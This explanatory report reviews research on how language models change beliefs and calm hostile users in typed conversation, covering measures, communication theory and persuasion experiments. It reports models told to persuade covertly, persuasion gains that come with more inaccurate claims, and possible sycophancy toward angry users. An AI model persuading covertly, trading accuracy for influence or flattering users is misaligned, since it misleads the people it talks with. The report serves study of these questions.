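# How language models persuade and calm people in text-only conversation

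## What is being measured: changed minds and lowered hostility

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People converse with the best-known ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly by typing. Some users disagree with what the model writes, and some are already angry when they start. Researchers have tested whether a typed conversation with a model changes what a person believes (persuasion) and whether it makes a person less angry or abusive (de-escalation).

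Changed minds and lowered hostility can occur separately, as two invented conversations show. In one, a user writes that her city should not close its centre to cars, because the shops depend on drivers. The model replies with sales figures from cities that tried it. She asks two questions and thanks it, and her agreement with the closure rises from 30 to 45 on a 100-point scale. She is calm throughout, so there is no anger to lower. In the other, a man whose refund is late opens with "You useless piece of junk, you people are thieves." The model gives the date on which the money will arrive and a number to call if it doesn't. He answers, "Fine. I'll wait until Friday." He is less angry but still thinks the company is dishonest, a belief the model's reply didn't address.

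Scholars have often defined persuasion by its purpose. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) quote a standard definition of it as communication "designed to influence others by modifying their beliefs, values, or attitudes". Experimenters need an outcome they can measure, so persuasion here means a measured change in a person's belief, attitude or choice caused by the other party's words.

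De-escalation also needs a clear definition. NICE, which issues guidance for health care in England, defines it as the use of verbal and non-verbal techniques "aimed at defusing anger and averting aggression", which would include failed attempts. *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* (Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health care and found that researchers defined and evaluated de-escalation in widely different ways. Many studies of training courses measured staff confidence, which can rise while patients stay just as angry. In this report, de-escalation means a measured fall in a person's anger, abuse or hostility during or after the conversation.

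### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. In a conversation, that text is everything both parties have written so far, usually preceded by instructions the user does not see (the system prompt). An insult in the third message is therefore part of the input for every later reply. Foote and colleagues, whose chatbots talked with people who had posted abuse on Reddit, gave the bot the whole conversation at each turn, along with the comment that moderators had removed. In typed conversation, the input leaves out the user's tone of voice and facial expressions, a loss that researchers have studied at length.

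The instructions shape the model's manner, and developers can rewrite them in an afternoon. When participants found the first bots condescending, Foote and colleagues told the next set to write more casually and to dwell less on the removed comment. Training also shapes the model's manner. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on judgments of which replies are better. Researchers can use training to make replies more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict belief change, generated at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the largest predicted change. Any finding about "AI persuasion" therefore applies to a particular model under particular instructions, and the same model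 may do much better or worse with other instructions.

### Four kinds of hostile interlocutor

"Hostile" covers people in quite different situations, and what works on one may do nothing for another.

A person can oppose the view the model argues for and still be courteous, like the woman with the car-free centre. Many persuasion experiments create this kind of disagreement on purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against each participant's existing position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. When the obstacle is disagreement, the natural outcome to measure is opinion.

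A person can be angry at the model or at the company behind it. Examples are the man waiting for his refund and the Reddit user who asked Foote and colleagues' bot, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" In such cases, the person is angry at whoever is trying to calm them, so each further message may irritate them more. The complaint may also be correct, in which case solving the problem matters more than how the reply is worded.

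When a user is angry at a third party, such as a neighbour, a former partner, a forum's moderators or the other political party, the model can easily win goodwill by agreeing. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, could plausibly calm the user for the length of a chat while deepening the grudge. A study of this kind of anger should therefore measure feelings toward the absent party as well as the mood of the conversation. In a study of dislike between political parties, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American partisans talk with a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party, then asked how they felt about real members of it.

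Lastly, people who abuse others online may be pleasant to a chatbot and vicious an hour later in a public thread, so the chat transcript is weak evidence of how they treat others online. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, posted automated public replies beneath insults on Reddit and tracked the insulters' later comments. Foote and colleagues instead invited such users into a private conversation.

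One person can fit several of these descriptions within ten minutes. Foote and colleagues chose participants who had abused other people, but some became hostile to the bot, some complained about Reddit's moderators, and many argued that the person they had insulted deserved it.

### The outcome measures

Attitude points measure how far participants move on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. Participants rate a statement such as "The government should raise the tax on fuel" before the conversation and again after it. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method with British adults. An average shift of ten points could come from everyone moving by ten, or from one person in five moving by fifty and the rest not at all. It does not mean that ten percent of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

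Researchers measure party warmth with the "feeling thermometer", a scale that American election surveys have used for decades. *Feeling Thermometers*, from the American National Election Studies (ANES), says that ratings above 50 degrees mean the respondent feels favorable and warm toward a person, ratings below 50 mean the respondent does not, and 50 is neutral. Researchers ask the same question about parties and their supporters. A participant whose rating of the other side rises from 15 to 28 has warmed considerably but still dislikes them. Warmth also differs from attitude, since someone can come to like Republicans more without moving toward any Republican policy, or move toward a Republican policy without liking Republicans more.

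The toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a comment rude or abusive. Most studies take it from Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the conversation. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) uses the plain reading of the score, in which 0.7 means that seven in ten readers would call the comment toxic.

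Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, after reviewing 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real forum, so a score does not correspond to a share of actual readers. The classifier also scores each text in isolation. Banter between friends and an attack on a stranger get the same score if the words are the same, and replies that oppose hate speech can be scored as hateful. Researchers must also choose a cut-off. Foote and colleagues required a score of 0.7 before inviting someone whose comment a human moderator had removed, and 0.85 where software had removed it. But when they measured later behaviour, they counted any comment at 0.5 or above as toxic.

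Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers, so scores from different years may not be comparable. A comparison between two groups over the same weeks, using one version of the classifier, is still useful despite most of these faults, because they distort both groups' scores alike. An average score of 0.3 for one person's comments, with no comparison, is much less informative. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of the service, so later studies will need another instrument.

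Requests for a manager serve as a sign of anger in customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used records from 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. A company can count these requests without surveying customers, who may give polite answers. But the count can fall because customers are calmer, because agents solve their problems sooner, or because customers have given up.

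Repeat offences are the most direct measure for people who abuse others. Foote and colleagues recorded whether moderators removed another of a participant's comments in the following four weeks and, for part of the sample, whether Reddit suspended the account. Hemphill and colleagues calculated the share of each user's comments that were personal insults. Their software counted a comment only if a trained classifier flagged it and a grammatical rule found an insulting word aimed at "you", so "he's an idiot" did not count. A user who stops posting also stops offending, so Foote and colleagues also tracked total comments.

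None of these measures can substitute for another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour such as signing a petition.

### Control groups and effect size

Anger fades by itself, and people who have just behaved badly tend to behave more typically afterwards. Foote and colleagues approached users soon after moderators had removed one of their toxic comments, probably when they were behaving unusually badly. Many would have posted milder comments over the next four weeks even without a chatbot, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the bot's effect.

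Researchers use a control group to estimate what would have happened without the conversation being tested. They assign participants at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start, and withhold the conversation from one group. In the Reddit study, the control group consisted of people who had agreed to take part but whom the bot never messaged. People who agree to discuss their conduct probably differ from people who ignore the invitation, so a control group of people who ignored it would have mixed that difference into the result.

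Some control groups do something other than the conversation being tested. Lira Luttges and colleagues had one group chat with a bot about cats and dogs and another play the video game Space Invaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), control participants had a neutral, non-political chat with ChatGPT. If the political conversation affects people and the chat about pets does not, the cause is unlikely to be enjoyment of chatting or the passage of time.

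Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people rate a policy at 40 on average. Half of them discuss it with a model and half chat about pets. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the control group 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group drifted upward by 2 without any argument. To compare this with a study that used a five-point scale, researchers divide by the typical spread of individual scores, the standard deviation. Say it is 24 in the first group and 26 in the control group. The formula for the effect size known as Cohen's d, as *Meaningful Associations Redux* presents it, then gives

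$$d = \frac{52 - 42}{\sqrt{(24^2 + 26^2)/2}} \approx \frac{10}{25} = 0.4$$

The groups differ by ten points, which is four tenths of a standard deviation (d = 0.4). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the first group would outscore a random member of the control group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The same ten points would give a d of 1.0 if the standard deviation were only 10, so the difference in points is worth reporting too.

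By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed these labels, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Even a tiny d can matter a great deal. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1. Sample size affects how precisely a study can estimate d. With a hundred people in each group, an estimate of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, and a study of that size could easily miss a real effect of 0.1.

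### What each kind of study can show

Paid experiments are the best tool for isolating causes because the researcher decides who talks with the model, about what and under which instructions, and nearly everyone stays to the end. Velez and colleagues point out that such designs measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, and that such conversations may be rare in ordinary use. Paid experiments on hostility also mostly study dislike of a group or a policy, and seldom a person in a rage, because paid participants have little reason to arrive furious.

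In a simulation, another language model plays the human user, so researchers can run thousands of quarrels without exposing anyone to abuse. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) tested assistants against simulated users with low, medium and high resistance, and used another model to judge whether each conflict had escalated or eased. A second judge model repeated the scoring to rule out quirks of the first. Agreement between judges makes the scores more dependable evidence of how the assistant behaves, but it cannot establish that an angry person would have calmed down.

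Field experiments randomize people in their ordinary setting and can record what they do afterwards, but their weakness is who takes part. Foote and colleagues sent 7,393 invitations, offered no payment and enrolled 893 people, about 12 percent. Because they randomized after consent, their causal conclusion applies only to people willing to talk with a bot about their behaviour. The other 88 percent may well include the most hostile. Hemphill and colleagues avoided this problem by replying to insults without asking first, but their bot only posted one of 35 messages the team had written in advance, so nobody had a real conversation. The study by Velez and colleagues falls between the laboratory and the field, since they recruited and paid people to use a chatbot for weeks but let them choose the topics.

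Records from deployed customer-service systems contain real complaints from customers who did not volunteer for research. When a company introduces an assistant in stages, as in the rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, researchers can compare agents who already have it with agents still waiting for it. The comparison is sound only if the two groups' results would have changed in similar ways without the assistant. Random assignment would have made this likely, but without it researchers must argue the point from the data. The assistant in that study also advised human agents, so any calming of customers was the work of both the agent and the assistant.

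## What text leaves out: theory and research on people

An agent on the phone can hear that a customer is shouting, but an agent reading the same words in a typed complaint can't. Psychologists studied this difference for decades before people began arguing with chatbots, in experiments that compared typed messages with phone calls, video and meetings in person. Almost none of the experiments tested conversation with a machine, but they suggest what a language model can and can't do with an angry person in a text-only conversation.

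### Four differences between speech and typing

When people type instead of speaking, they lose tone of voice, so "Great, thanks for your help" could express gratitude or contempt. They also can't see each other's frowns and nods. But they have more time to think and edit, so they can delete an insult before sending it. Their words also stay on the screen, where either person can reread or quote them later.

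Text-only conversation deprives both the model and the person of voice and facial expression. The model has to infer anger from insults, capital letters and exclamation marks, and a furious man who writes in formal sentences gives few such signs. A nurse facing an angry patient can lower her voice and step back, but a model can convey calm only through its wording, and "I understand this is frustrating" may read as patronizing to someone who is already annoyed.

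Text gives people time before they reply and leaves a written record, and either could help or harm. A ten-minute delay may let the writer calm down, or think of something crueller. In a conversation with a model, only the user needs the delay, since the model can produce an even-tempered reply within seconds of an insult. People can use the record to settle a quarrel about who promised what, but they can also reread the words that offended them.

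In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues reported five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by email. Two of the experiments suggested that this happens because a writer who means a sentence sarcastically "hears" the sarcasm in it and has trouble imagining a reader who doesn't. In a quarrel, then, both people may think they have made their tone clear when neither has. Anyone who writes a bot's instructions or stock replies can make the same mistake, because a sentence meant kindly can seem cold to the reader.

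### What the theories predict for a hostile exchange

The main theories differ on what people do when cues are missing. In the oldest, missing cues are simply a loss. In 1976 the psychologists John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie proposed that media vary in social presence, the sense of being with another person. Media richness theory, which Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed in the 1980s, ranks media by how many cues they carry and how quickly people can respond. In-person meetings rank highest and impersonal documents lowest, and Daft and Lengel recommended rich media for ambiguous matters. Both theories imply that a hostile exchange should go worst in text and improve as the parties add voice and then video.

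John Suler, also a psychologist, looked at the effect on the writer. In 2004 he described the "online disinhibition effect", the tendency to say things online that one would hold back in person. The writer may be anonymous, can't see how the reader reacts, and may not have to face a reply for hours. Suler also described a benign form, in which people confide fears or admit faults. So his account predicts both more abuse and more candour in text, and a chatbot could strengthen both, since no person is there to be hurt or to pass judgment. Similarly, Foote and colleagues argued that people may be less defensive about what they did when talking to their Reddit bots, because they don't fear a listener's judgment.

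Joseph Walther proposed the hyperpersonal model in 1996 to explain why some people who meet online come to like each other more than people who meet in person. In his account, writers choose their words to show their best side, readers fill in what is missing with flattering guesses, and each then behaves as the other expects. Applied to a quarrel, the model suggests that much depends on the first impression. A reader with some goodwill imagines a kind voice behind "I see what you mean," while a reader with a grievance may imagine a sneer. The hostile reading is an extension of Walther's idea, since he set out to explain liking.

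All of these theories concern two people. A fourth line of work, "Computers Are Social Actors", bears on whether they also apply to a person and a program. Clifford Nass and colleagues, who began it in the 1990s, argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that a computer is a machine. In Foote and colleagues' summary, cues such as responsiveness and apparent empathy lead users to fall back on the habits they have with people. If that is right, findings about human quarrels, including the habit of returning courtesy, should largely apply to conversations with models. Otherwise, insulting a bot may be more like venting frustration at an object, and the bot's politeness would make little difference.

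### How a voice changes the impression of an opponent

Social presence theory has good support on one point, that people think less of an opponent when they read the opponent's views than when they hear them. For *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) filmed six people with strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Almost 300 online participants then watched one of the videos, heard only its sound, or read a transcript. They rated the speaker from -3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more) on traits such as being rational, sophisticated and self-restrained. Among participants who did not share the speaker's view, readers gave an average rating of 0.06 and listeners 0.63 (d = 0.55). Adding the picture raised the average to 0.82, which was not significantly higher than sound alone, so the voice accounted for most of the difference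 between transcript and video in this experiment.

Transcripts of speech can look clumsy, so the researchers next tested whether careful writing would close the gap. Eight voters in the 2016 American presidential primaries explained their choice of candidate twice, speaking for up to 3 minutes and typing for up to 12. Among participants who disagreed with them, the voice versions still scored higher than the text versions, 0.71 against 0.19 (d = 0.46), and the typed statements did not score significantly higher than the transcripts. In a third experiment, on the weekend before the general election, the difference between voice and text was d = 0.36.

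Schroeder and colleagues expected voice to matter mainly between people who disagree, because people are quickest to think an opponent stupid. The first experiment fitted this, but in the next two, voice also improved ratings among people who agreed. Voice seems to be helpful in general, but more needed between people who disagree.

Participants who disagreed also reported being more persuaded when they heard the speaker (2.49 versus 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6, d = 0.29). This is weak evidence that their beliefs changed, because the researchers asked people how much they thought their beliefs had changed and averaged their answers with other ratings, including how rational the speaker's beliefs were.

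In a fourth experiment, a text-to-speech program read the voters' words aloud. On traits of warmth and emotional depth, participants who disagreed with the voters rated them at -0.04, compared with 0.37 for the real voice and 0.41 for the transcript. A flat synthetic voice was therefore worse than no voice. Synthetic speech has improved greatly since 2017, so we can infer little from this result about models given a voice today, but it is evidence against the idea that every added cue helps.

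These results also suggest that when a model out-persuades human experts in typed debate, part of its lead may come from the format. Typing keeps the experts from using their voices, which would probably have made them seem more thoughtful, but it doesn't put a text-only model at the same disadvantage.

### Trust, requests and changed attitudes

In this research, text falls furthest behind asking in person when a stranger asks for a favour. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016, *Ask in Person*) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire. Some students asked in person on campus and others asked by email, with scripts as similar as possible. On average, 7.15 of the ten strangers agreed in person and 0.21 agreed by email, or about one person in 48. The students had expected about five to agree either way.

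Emails are easy to ignore, and many recipients may never have read the request. A second experiment partly removes this problem, because the people asked to proofread a document for free had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar. On average, 5.43 of every seven people agreed when asked in person, and 2.43 when asked by email. The email figure is based on only 44 people, from whom the researchers drew repeated samples to match the size of the other group. People asked by email trusted the requester less and felt less empathy, and the requesters had not foreseen either difference. According to a summary from Toronto Metropolitan University, a 2022 follow-up by the same researchers also found that people underestimate the advantage of asking in person over using any medium, and of richer media over email.

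Unlike a student who opens a stranger's email, a chatbot's user usually started the conversation and wants something from it. The finding applies more directly to bots that message people first, such as those that contact people who have posted abuse. Their invitations are unsolicited text from an unknown sender, the kind of message people trusted least.

Text loses much less when the aim is to change an opinion. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans, using selections from 72 persuasive clips (48 political advertisements and 24 about COVID-19). For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see nothing. Compared with the transcript, video made people more confident that the events shown had really happened, by 0.26 and 0.28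 standard deviations in the two experiments, but increased agreement with the message's claim by only 0.08 and 0.11.

Those gaps are small in absolute terms, but so were the effects of the messages. Reading a transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, so in the experiment with political advertisements the video had roughly double the effect of the text. Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overstated the advantage of video, since a transcript with descriptions of the pictures is dull writing, and a good article might persuade better. Their participants also couldn't reply. A model can respond to the particular reason a person gives, which a clip or transcript can't, and this might matter far more than sound or picture.

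Negotiation experiments show a similar split between liking and results. Email carries fewer cues than a meeting, and replies come later. *The Role of Digital Channels in Predicting Objective and Subjective Negotiation Outcomes* (Raveendhran, Kim and Ryu, 2022) separated these two differences by comparing video calls with live text chat, where people also reply right away. In the first experiment, 132 business students bargained in pairs over a job offer with eight issues, from salary to holidays. On issues where both sides could gain by trading what each cared about less, the video group averaged 6,660 points and the chat group 6,581, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over two experiments, students who used video were more satisfied, had better impressions of their partner and were more willing to bargain with them again.

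This comparison is more relevant than the ones with email because live chat is the closest human equivalent of typing to a model. It suggests that being limited to text loses a model some goodwill but has little effect on the substance of an agreement. However, none of the students was angry, and goodwill may matter more when one party is angry.

### Anger in typed disputes

*The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) examines real anger in disputes between eBay buyers and sellers, using records from SquareTrade, a company that mediated them. The researchers removed cases with no real dispute, no reply or no clear outcome, which left 355. In each, one party had typed a complaint and the other had typed a response before any mediator stepped in. Software measured the share of words that express anger, such as "hate" and "pissed".

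Angry complaints tended to draw angry responses, with a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Disputes with more anger on either side were somewhat less likely to settle, and the researchers attributed the harm of an angry complaint to the angry response it provoked. The correlation could also arise because some deals enrage everyone involved. It held when the researchers accounted for the sum at stake and the parties' reputations, but they couldn't measure how badly anyone had behaved. Their word count also misses sarcasm and icy politeness, so it probably underestimates anger.

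Willingness to solve the problem spread too, though less. When the complaint contained an offer or another sign that the writer wanted to settle, the response was more likely to contain one, with a correlation of 0.16. The two correlations come from different kinds of measure and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that a model's courtesy spreads as easily as a user's anger.

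Friedman and colleagues suspected that typing both frees people to express anger and makes them think before they write. They had no face-to-face disputes for comparison, so their data can't show which effect is larger. Angry complaints reduced the chance of settlement except when the person complained about already had a bad reputation on eBay, perhaps because that person had more to lose from another bad review.

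*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004) reports experiments in which people bargained through a computer and were told about their opponent's mood. They conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, because they used the emotion to judge how far the opponent would go. Conceding to someone is not the same as calming them, though, and a model that gave in whenever a user got angry would reward the anger.

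### Returning rudeness in kind

The pattern in the eBay disputes is an example of what linguists call the Principle of (Im)politeness Reciprocity. It holds that people in a conversation keep politeness and impoliteness in balance, answering thanks with thanks and insults with insults. Most earlier evidence concerned politeness. In *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025) tested whether the principle applies to impoliteness, using closely matched sets of online and face-to-face interactions. They coded the impoliteness in each and mapped who directed it at whom.

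The principle held for impoliteness in both settings, and impoliteness was about as common face to face as online. This counts against a strong version of Suler's account, in which typing by itself makes people ruder. The weaker claim, that people are sometimes less restrained when they can't be seen, could still be true. Raveendhran and colleagues cite earlier negotiation research in which people who couldn't see each other were more competitive and hostile. Matching the two sets of data closely may also have removed some distinctive features of online quarrels, such as large audiences of strangers.

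Culpeper and colleagues did find significant differences in how impoliteness escalated in the quarrels, in the role of third parties, and in the use of sarcasm and resonance, which is the reuse of another speaker's words. A written record makes resonance easy because anyone can copy an opponent's phrase and use it against them. A private chat with a model lacks the third parties who influence public quarrels.

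Because people tend to match each other's insults, a model that stays polite should at least keep a quarrel from escalating, since it gives the user no new rudeness to return. But this tendency doesn't show that steady courtesy will make a rude person polite. The user may become polite to restore the balance, or may find the politeness infuriating because it ignores the fight. Models learned from human writing, so they might also return insults themselves. Researchers have tested this by replaying filmed arguments to ChatGPT.

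### Why text may help people who are already hostile

Face-to-face cues can make conversation worse when people are hostile, according to a 2012 meta-analysis by Roderick Swaab and colleagues, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. Kellogg Insight's *Sight Over Sound* (2011) described the work before publication. The studies covered negotiation and group decisions in which the parties could or couldn't see and hear each other. Their findings had varied widely, and the researchers explained the differences by sorting the parties according to how willing they were to cooperate.

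| Attitude at the start | Effect of seeing and hearing each other |
|---|---|
| Neutral, often strangers | Better outcomes |
| Cooperative | No difference |
| Hostile or out for personal gain | Worse outcomes |

Strangers use tone and expression to build rapport, and then trust each other enough to share information. Cooperative partners don't need these cues because they already assume the best of each other. Between enemies, tone and expression convey contempt. A raised voice or a rolled eye confirms each side's low opinion of the other, both become more defensive, and they stop sharing useful information. The researchers wrote that rich channels, meaning those that carry tone and expression, can "escalate (already existing) non-cooperative predispositions". For tense talks, they suggested restricting direct communication and bringing in a mediator.

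Text may therefore help a hostile pair by filtering out provocations that neither party could otherwise hide. This prediction contradicts media richness theory but fits the everyday advice to put a heated matter in writing. The evidence is limited because Swaab and colleagues measured the quality of agreements and decisions, not anger, and people can reach a good agreement while hating each other. The later experiment with business students also fits only partly, because those students had no quarrel with their partners, so video should have improved their deals, but it mainly improved their feelings.

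The result may also not fully apply when one party is a model. Text helps two enemies because it hides hostility on both sides. A model with a voice could be programmed to sound calm whatever the user shouted, so the user would have no hostile tone to react to, and switching to text would remove a voice that might soothe them. But an angry user might hear that calm voice as smug, in which case text could calm them better. Research on people can't settle this, because few people can stay perfectly calm through an hour of abuse.

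### Predictions for experiments on models

Taken together, the theories and human experiments give predictions that researchers could check with models:

- Giving a persuasive model a voice or a face should add little to its effect on attitudes, perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation if the results for political video carry over.
- The same change should do more for how much users like and trust the model, even when their opinions move no further than they would in text. A flat or artificial voice could have the opposite effect.
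- If people treat computers as social actors, users should become less rude after a polite reply than after a curt one. If users are equally rude after both, the reciprocity principle doesn't extend to machines.
- Voice should help most with neutral users and least with hostile ones. If hostile users calm down faster with a voice than in text, Swaab and colleagues' model fails for conversations with machines and media richness theory gains support.
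- If Suler is right, users should both insult a text-only model more than a model with a voice and admit more to it about their own conduct.
- If readers fill gaps according to their first impression, identical replies should seem kinder to users who begin with goodwill than to users who begin with a grievance, and the difference should be larger in text than in speech.

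## Controlled experiments on persuasion: how much, and by what means

In the largest experiments so far, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, a typed conversation of about nine minutes moved people's political opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Nineteen models argued for stances on 707 political issues, and the researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the participant. The paper originally reported 76,977 participants, but according to a correction of February 2026, these were responses from 42,357 people. Anyone who returned for a later experiment had already read a debriefing on the purpose of the first, so some participants probably knew that the model was instructed to persuade them.

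The participants were adults in the United Kingdom who take online surveys for pay. Each rated their agreement with a stance, for example that the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more, and wrote down their reasons. The model was instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

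### Model size and the developer's training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Commercial models differ in many ways besides size, so the researchers gave ten openly available models the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these ten, a tenfold increase in initial training computation was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion.

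The pattern disappeared among commercial models, where a tenfold increase in computation added an estimated 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to +1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both of those models are probably several times larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. That is slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

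The two versions differed in their post-training, the later training done by the developer. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the comparison shows how much post-training can matter but not which part of it caused the difference. To find out, the researchers trained models for persuasion themselves.

### Training a model to persuade

They tried two methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good examples. The researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant ended furthest above the prediction, and trained two versions of Llama, Meta's open model, on about 9,300 of them. Persuasion rose by 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that many of the selected conversations were not unusually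 persuasive, since a participant can move further than predicted for reasons unrelated to the model's arguments, such as a weakly held opinion.

The second method uses a reward model, a separate program that scores possible replies. It worked in these steps:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they already knew how far the participant's opinion had moved.
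2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first exchange, the second exchange and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and later ratings of the chat, which kept it from fitting too closely to quirks of the data.
4. In new conversations, the reward model scored the talking model's candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

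Suppose a participant writes that net zero would push up her heating bill. One candidate reply sympathises and asks what she pays now. Another gives figures on how gas prices have driven bills. If the reward model predicts a final shift of 6 points after the first reply and 9 after the second (invented numbers), she sees only the second.

This method only picks the best of what the talking model would have written anyway, so it should help most when the candidates differ a lot. The results fit that. The two Llama models gained 2.3 points on a baseline of 7.3, or about a third. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a baseline of 9.8, and the researchers suspect that their candidates were too similar for selection to matter much.

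The post-training gain of "as much as 51%" in the paper's abstract is a maximum, and it is consistent with the result for the smaller Llama model. According to the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matches or exceeds the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is probably the most important result in practice, because a model that small can run on a laptop, where no developer can monitor its use or withdraw access. However, post-training it this way requires a large set of past conversations with measured outcomes, and collecting those took tens of thousands of paid participants.

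### Instructions and personal details

Changing the instructions takes far fewer resources. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The simplest was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a technique. With "deep canvassing", the model drew out the participant's views at length before arguing. With "moral reframing", it tied the stance to values the participant had expressed. Other prompts called for stories, evidence of what other people think, or the rhetoric of parliamentary debate.

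The best prompt told the model to rely on facts and evidence, preferably new to the participant. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt, which is the 27 percent increase reported in the abstract. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which come from research on conversations between people, did worse than the plain prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may fail here because a machine is using them. A participant who would enjoy having a canvasser listen to him may find it tedious when a chatbot keeps asking what he thinks.

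Tailoring arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive, though commentators have worried for years that campaigns could do this with voters. The researchers tested three methods. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such details, and gave the reward model a profile covering age, education, party and more. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point.

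The comparison covers only the value of extra information about the person, beyond what comes up in conversation. What the participant says may still matter, since even a model without a profile could read every message and answer the objection in it.

### Facts, and how many of them are true

Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these gains arose because the models made more checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models.

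Those numbers are slightly weaker evidence of cause and effect than they appear. The researchers randomized the prompts but did not separately control the number of claims. The prompt that produced the most claims also told the model to lead with its strongest evidence and correct common misconceptions, so better evidence, not just more of it, could explain part of the gain. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts is 0.77, but the margin of error runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

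Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81 percent were accurate by this measure. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed when the researchers varied one thing at a time.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
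|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use facts, in place of other prompts | +2.3 over the plain prompt, all models | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025) |

When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, against 78 percent with other prompts. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages to test the automatic accuracy ratings, and the two sets of ratings largely agreed (a correlation of 0.84). But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for the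 models with the worst scores.

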